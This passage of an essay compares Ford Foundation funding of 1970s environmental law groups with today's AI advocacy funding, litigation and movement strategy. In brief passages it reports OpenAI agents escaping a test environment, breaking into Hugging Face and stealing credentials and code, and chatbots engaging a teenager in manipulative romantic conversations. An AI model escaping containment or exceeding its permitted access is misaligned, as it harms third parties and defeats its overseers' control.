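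The second criterion probably biases the sample towards successful fields, since historians write more about fields that grew. Muehlhauser also included two fields that stayed small, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Their advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of established scientists, who then shut them out. He is unsure how much this mattered, because the ideas may not have been feasible.

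He says he studied only bioethics closely, and he thinks $10–20 million from early funders probably helped transform medical ethics. The other cases are impressions, mostly without citations, and he warns that they are more likely to be wrong. He limited himself to less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement.

He finds that most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, have a record of working. He concludes that environmentalism is an exception, because its success was "organic" and even accidental, and owed more to many small supporters than to any funder's plan. He bases this on the polls, the membership figures and the odd history of NEPA. He also finds the success surprising, because environmental campaigns tend to obstruct big business and their benefits are spread thinly over many people. Wealthy companies could, by contrast,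 profit from promoting the ideas of free-market economics. Advocates of AI regulation are in much the same position as the environmentalists.

The study's conclusion is about the environmental movement as a whole. The evidence is consistent with Ford having mattered a great deal to NRDC but very little to the movement, so the study is not evidence against funding an AI law group.

It is hard to establish whether the study changed any AI grants. AI safety funders later paid for fellowships, workshops and courses, but Muehlhauser calls such methods obvious, and the funders would probably have tried them anyway. The study more plausibly had an influence through Muehlhauser, who later led the organisation's grantmaking on AI governance and policy.

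Two other writers have drawn nearly opposite lessons from the same movement. In 2023 Erik Hoel wrote that activism was the correct response to climate change in 1970, and that AI safety advocates should copy what works for climate activists, "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes this and credits the climate movement with tying immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, to long-term risks.

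AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* argues that the environmental movement's main mistake was to ally with Al Gore and the Democrats in the 1990s without also courting rising Republicans. The movement then lost fights over badly designed proposals, such as a 1993 energy tax with exemptions for favoured industries, and adopted its allies' positions on unrelated issues. The paper advises AI safety activists to make friends in both parties, stay on their own subject and be honest about uncertainty. AI Impacts concedes that one movement is a weak basis for general rules.

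That essay does not mention Ford or NRDC, but their early history supports its main point. Republicans helped found NRDC and later helped save its tax exemption. Hoel's advice looks worse in light of that history, although the law groups benefited from Earth Day, which was a loud public event.

### Humanity AI

Priya Shanker's article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review makes the loosest use of Ford's past. Shanker urges donors with new AI fortunes to learn from older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, which spent decades seeding networks of organisations and dealt with critics on every side. Shanker lists stronger environmental protection among their achievements but doesn't name a particular grantee.

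Ford is now one of ten foundations behind Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years. Ford also joined an earlier ten-funder effort that committed more than $200 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at Humanity AI's launch in autumn 2025 that the partners planned to coordinate their own grants first and pool money the following year. In public, the partners justify the fund by discussing present-day AI and don't cite NRDC or public interest law.

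In May 2026 Humanity AI announced "more than $18 million" in grants, including $10 million for a later open call. It awarded the other $8 million immediately. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Pulitzer Center and the Partnership on AI. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research group Data & Society that will begin with public discussions in libraries.

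NRDC's launch grant was worth about $3.5 million in 2026 money, seven times the average grant from Humanity AI, which divided $5 million among ten groups. The comparison is a little unfair, because NRDC was new and had almost no other income, while Humanity AI chose groups with a track record. In that respect, Humanity AI's grants are more like Ford's support for EDF. They also fund different work from Ford's grants, mostly research, policy advocacy, journalism and public discussion. Even Student Defense, a legal group that sues on behalf of students, got its grant to help colleges write guidance on AI.

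The open call followed on September 10, with applications due by October 21. According to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), grants run from $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, and research-only projects are ineligible. Workers, teachers, students and artists are supposed to set the agenda. Humanity AI (2026) particularly invited applicants who had not thought they had a role in shaping AI. Ford once wanted establishment lawyers on every board, and has since moved a long way towards its critics.

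The funders who worry about catastrophe are closer to the old Ford Foundation in this respect. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe an elite-led community with close ties to a few major donors, and contrast it with the mass movements for the climate and for animals. The community's main concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control, and it puts much of its effort into technical research. It shares some aims with the kinds of groups Humanity AI supports, such as independent audits and protection against manipulation, but researchers who fear human extinction want different things from grants than workers who lose their jobs to software.

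The difference is clear from another $10 million call that autumn, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. Astralis and its partner Macroscopic Ventures offered grants mostly between $100,000 and $2 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer. They wanted researchers, writers, builders and conveners to work on topics such as the chip supply chain and the verification of international agreements. The deadline was October 23, two days after Humanity AI's, but few groups could sensibly have applied to both.

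## Which conditions of 1970 hold for AI advocacy now?

The environmental law groups started work just as Congress was giving them laws to enforce. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let any citizen sue a polluter for exceeding the act's limits, or sue the EPA for failing to do something the act required. NRDC used the act to sue the EPA over airborne lead, most of which then came from car exhaust. The EPA accepted that lead was harmful but would not list it as a pollutant that needed an air quality standard. NRDC did not have to prove that lead had made a particular child ill, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the agency to list it.

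AI groups have no such federal law. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most capable models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none is law. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

### What AI groups can sue under

Some states have gone further than Congress, but they have mostly left enforcement to state officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for a breach, though employees can sue if a company punishes them for reporting certain dangers. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, also relies on the state's attorney general.

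The companies also write many of the commitments that SB 53 requires them to keep. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), from a coalition that monitors OpenAI, calls the framework "a watered-down version" of the company's older safety policy. The new framework omits the older policy's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities.

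A separate California law covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. It does let private people sue, if a breach has injured them. Otherwise lawyers mostly rely on older law that nobody wrote with AI in mind:

| Law | Who can usually sue | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability, negligence | Injured people and their families | Harm that the product caused |
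| Consumer protection | Attorneys general; in many states, consumers too | Deceptive or unfair conduct, and usually a loss if a consumer sues |
| Charity law | Mainly attorneys general | Misuse of a charity's assets or purpose |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Breach of the act or of the company's own framework |
| California's companion chatbot law | Injured users | A breach that caused the injury |

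Most of the private routes in the table require an injury, and federal courts won't hear any case without one. This is a problem for people who want to prevent a catastrophe. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists argued that the government would probably intercept their calls. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because a future injury must be "certainly impending". Somebody suing to stop a dangerous AI model would have to show that the model was about to harm them in particular, and that an order against its developer would prevent the harm. A one-in-ten chance of disaster would probably not be enough. The Sierra Club could meet the injury requirement more easily, by finding members who went walking in Mineral King.

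Standing is much easier to establish once an incident has caused harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment, broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and stolen credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face could presumably show an injury, but it has its own lawyers and its own reasons to sue or not. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state of California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

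### Tech Justice Law and the Garcia case

Tech Justice Law is probably the closest thing in AI to a 1970s public-interest law firm. Meetali Jain, who began her career representing terrorism suspects after the September 11 attacks, founded and runs it. The group's *Meet Our Team* page lists seven people, including a legal fellow and a communications consultant. Its lawyers start from the idea, set out in its *Ensuring AI Safety*, that conduct illegal for a person should stay illegal when software carries it out.

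In October 2024 the group and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a private law firm, sued the chatbot company Character Technologies on behalf of Megan Garcia. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of romantic and sexual conversations with chatbot characters. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. Garcia alleged that the company had recklessly designed a manipulative product and marketed it to children. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had rehired them that August in a $2.7 billion deal.

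Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge rejected that argument for the time being and let most of the case proceed, including a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing. Tech Justice Law says she concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reads the ruling more narrowly, saying that she declined to decide "at this stage" and allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. Her statement that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech, quoted in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, fits the narrower reading. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory.

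No higher court decided the question in this case. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed no terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

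A public interest lawyer wants a precedent, but a bereaved client is entitled to settle. Garcia's case still seems to have had an effect. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in October 2025, as the lawsuits mounted, though a federal inquiry was also under way. Other families also sued. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) lists seven new product liability suits against OpenAI in a single month, and Tech Justice Law announced more against the company in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

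Halpern's argument about diffuse interests does not apply to these cases, because each family has a claim of its own that is large enough for private firms to take. Susman Godfrey, a well-known trial firm, joined Tech Justice Law in a suit against OpenAI in June 2026. Since private firms already take some of this work, donations probably matter more for cases that offer no damages.

It is hard to say who pays for Tech Justice Law's share. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Donate Now* describes the group as an initiative of the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit watchdog, although the group now has its own board. Grantable's *Campaign for Accountability Inc*, which draws on tax filings, lists $4.4 million in grants to the watchdog between 2020 and 2024, with the New Venture Fund as the largest donor. The filings don't show how much of that money went to the AI cases.

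### LASST and OpenAI's charity

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) works on the risks that concern funders worried about catastrophe. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator, founded it in 2024, according to AIWI's *LASST*, and it runs a fund that pays the legal costs of AI whistleblowers. Its listed work is mostly friend-of-the-court briefs, public records requests and advocacy to officials, and includes no lawsuits of its own.

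LASST's best-known work concerns OpenAI, which began as a charity to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In December 2024 the company proposed to take control of its business away from the nonprofit. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, so LASST helped organise a coalition to lobby the officials who can. Whitmer was one of the main writers of Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. In the same month as the letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) asked California to sue and to move the charity's assets to an independent nonprofit.

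OpenAI then dropped its original proposal. In October 2025 the two attorneys general let it become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, in return for 20 concessions. The company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a model's release.

LASST says its work "helped convince" OpenAI to retreat. That is plausible, but LASST's contribution is hard to measure because Elon Musk was suing the company over the same issue and former employees had joined the protest. The coalition called the final deal a major loss for the public, and critics told LAist that the for-profit company could still end up in charge.

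The first year's evidence is mixed. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's case that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. By September 2026, though, Not For Private Gain could find no staff dedicated to the nonprofit's oversight of the company, and Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. It is unclear whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes that led to the Hugging Face attack. Charity law gave the coalition leverage over OpenAI only because OpenAI began as a charity, so it gives no similar leverage over Google and Meta, which were never charities.

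LASST does this on very little money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $150,000 for it, $50,000 of which depended on matching gifts. The full amount is less than a twentieth of NRDC's launch grant in today's money, and under half a percent of the $34 million the fund recommended that year. The same round recommended $516,000 for Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that worked with LASST on the OpenAI dispute, and $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute.

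### Gifts from AI fortunes

The shortage of money may not last. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports this figure alongside a similar one from Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving. A thousandth of that $37 billion would be more than Ford gave its three environmental groups between 1970 and 1977, even after adjusting for inflation.

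The estimate depends on both companies going public at close to their present valuations. Its payout rate also looks optimistic, because the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, about 0.5% of its nearly $200 billion stake.

Any of this money that reaches AI advocates would come from the companies they want to regulate. TNW points out that if AI shares fell, the budget for scrutinising AI would shrink too. Campos and Schiff, who worry about friendship as well as money, compare AI safety to a world in which environmental activists and oil executives are close friends. They suggest that such ties could discourage funders from backing anything too hostile to the industry. The companies also give directly to nonprofits. Varela's *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence* discusses the grants, free tools and staff they now offer, including a $150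 million Anthropic programme.

Ford might seem to show that the worry is overblown. Its endowment came from a car fortune, and NRDC's suit over lead was bad for cars that ran on leaded petrol. The foundation also still had ties to Ford Motor when it funded NRDC in 1970. It owned shares in the company, which it finished selling in 1974, and Henry Ford II, who ran the company, was a trustee until 1976. When he left, he complained that the foundation's work showed little recognition that capitalism had paid for it.

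The Ford Foundation and Ford Motor Company were separate mostly because different people made their decisions. The foundation's shares had carried no votes while it held them, so it had no part in running the company. Bundy and his staff were not car executives, and by 1970 most of the trustees had no connection with the business. The advisory committee of lawyers also stood between the foundation's money and the lawsuits. An angry trustee could resign, but he couldn't stop a grant by himself.

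The OpenAI Foundation fails this test badly, since almost all its directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's founders fail it too, because they still run the company. Anthropic's employees are harder to judge. An employee who leaves, sells their shares and gives the proceeds to an independent fund is in much the same position as the Ford Foundation was after 1974. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who makes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, falls somewhere in between. He invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round, but he runs neither company, and outside evaluators advise him on grants.

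### The Center for AI Policy

An advocacy group can close if it loses a few funders, as the Center for AI Policy did in 2025 when it ran out of money. The group had lobbied Congress for strong laws on catastrophic AI risk, including licences for the most advanced models. In two years its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices had accepted its edits to draft bills.

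Former staff partly blame the funders. They estimate that less than 3% of AI safety money goes to advocacy, and that the major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as people with advocacy experience. Research is also safer to fund, because a bad paper mostly wastes effort, while bad lobbying can turn one political party against an issue. Under tax law, donors also can't deduct gifts to groups that exist mainly to lobby, and many foundations can't make such gifts.

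People who know the funders give an explanation that is less flattering to the centre. They say it hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. They also say its staff disagreed about direction and two members of the founding team left early. The centre's defenders concede most of this and admit that nobody really knows how much effect it had. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it more than once, so the funders did not simply refuse to pay for advocacy.

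Both accounts may be right. If a group has only a handful of possible donors, its closure is poor evidence of whether it was weak or merely out of favour with people who think alike. Edelman preferred many small funders for this reason. NRDC depended on one funder, but survived because Ford kept supporting it for years while it gained members.

### A mass movement or narrow groups

Those members came from a public that already cared about pollution. Americans are uneasy about AI too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than the immigration agency ICE. But in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. A march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people.

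Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First takes this as a reason to organise around jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. He argues that Congress will eventually pass AI legislation, and that the constituencies that get involved will shape it. Researchers cannot match the industry's money, so they need allies with votes.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would do more harm than good. He thinks a movement needs a fixed demand, while the useful demands on AI keep changing with the technology. A campaign that had rallied people behind a particular limit on computing power would now be defending an obsolete number. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but people can't see the risk of extinction fall in the same way. He expects more popular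 causes to take over the movement.

He also fears that organising would discredit the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a bill, and he thinks they did so because the opposition looked genuine. If safety donors had organised that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as paid for. He would rather see narrow groups with constituencies of their own, such as Encode.

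The two sides disagree mainly about whether public unease will help AI safety without anyone organising it. The Senate vote supports Leicht, but it blocked a bad law, which is usually easier than passing a good one. His point about changing demands seems to matter less for litigators, who can hold a company to existing laws.

His concern about extremists gained some force in April 2026, when somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted on the Discord server of PauseAI, a protest group that condemned the attack.

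Campos and Schiff think the field lacks a mass following because its founders treated AI risk as a technical problem, which left most people with nothing to do, whereas anyone could recycle or eat less meat. They suggest learning from Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with few resources who negotiated with companies such as Revlon while running advertisements against them. They also think a wider base of small donors would have made the field less vulnerable to the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had been one of its large funders. The field's lawyers share some of its habits. Bliss (2024) interviewed lawyers who work on existential risk and found that they choose goals through formal procedures meant to reduce bias, which is hard to reconcile with mobilising a broader movement.

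### How long the environmental groups had

NRDC opened in 1970 and won its cases on lead and toxic chemicals in 1976. A law group that opened now and took as long would win its first big cases in 2032. Other movements took longer. Transformer notes that British abolitionists formed their committee in 1787, ended the slave trade in 1807 and needed almost three more decades to end slavery itself.

AI companies change much faster than that. OpenAI last updated its main safety policy in April 2025. In the 17 months that followed, it changed its corporate structure, its agents broke into another company, and it built a model that it rated as having critical cyberattack capabilities. The Garcia case took about 15 months from filing to settlement, which is quick for a lawsuit, but Character.AI had already changed its product before the case settled.

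Some court cases move quickly, however. CLASP's lawyers won their pipeline injunction within weeks because Congress had just created a clear legal duty that they could enforce, and because their clients used the land. Lawyers suing over future harms from AI have neither advantage.
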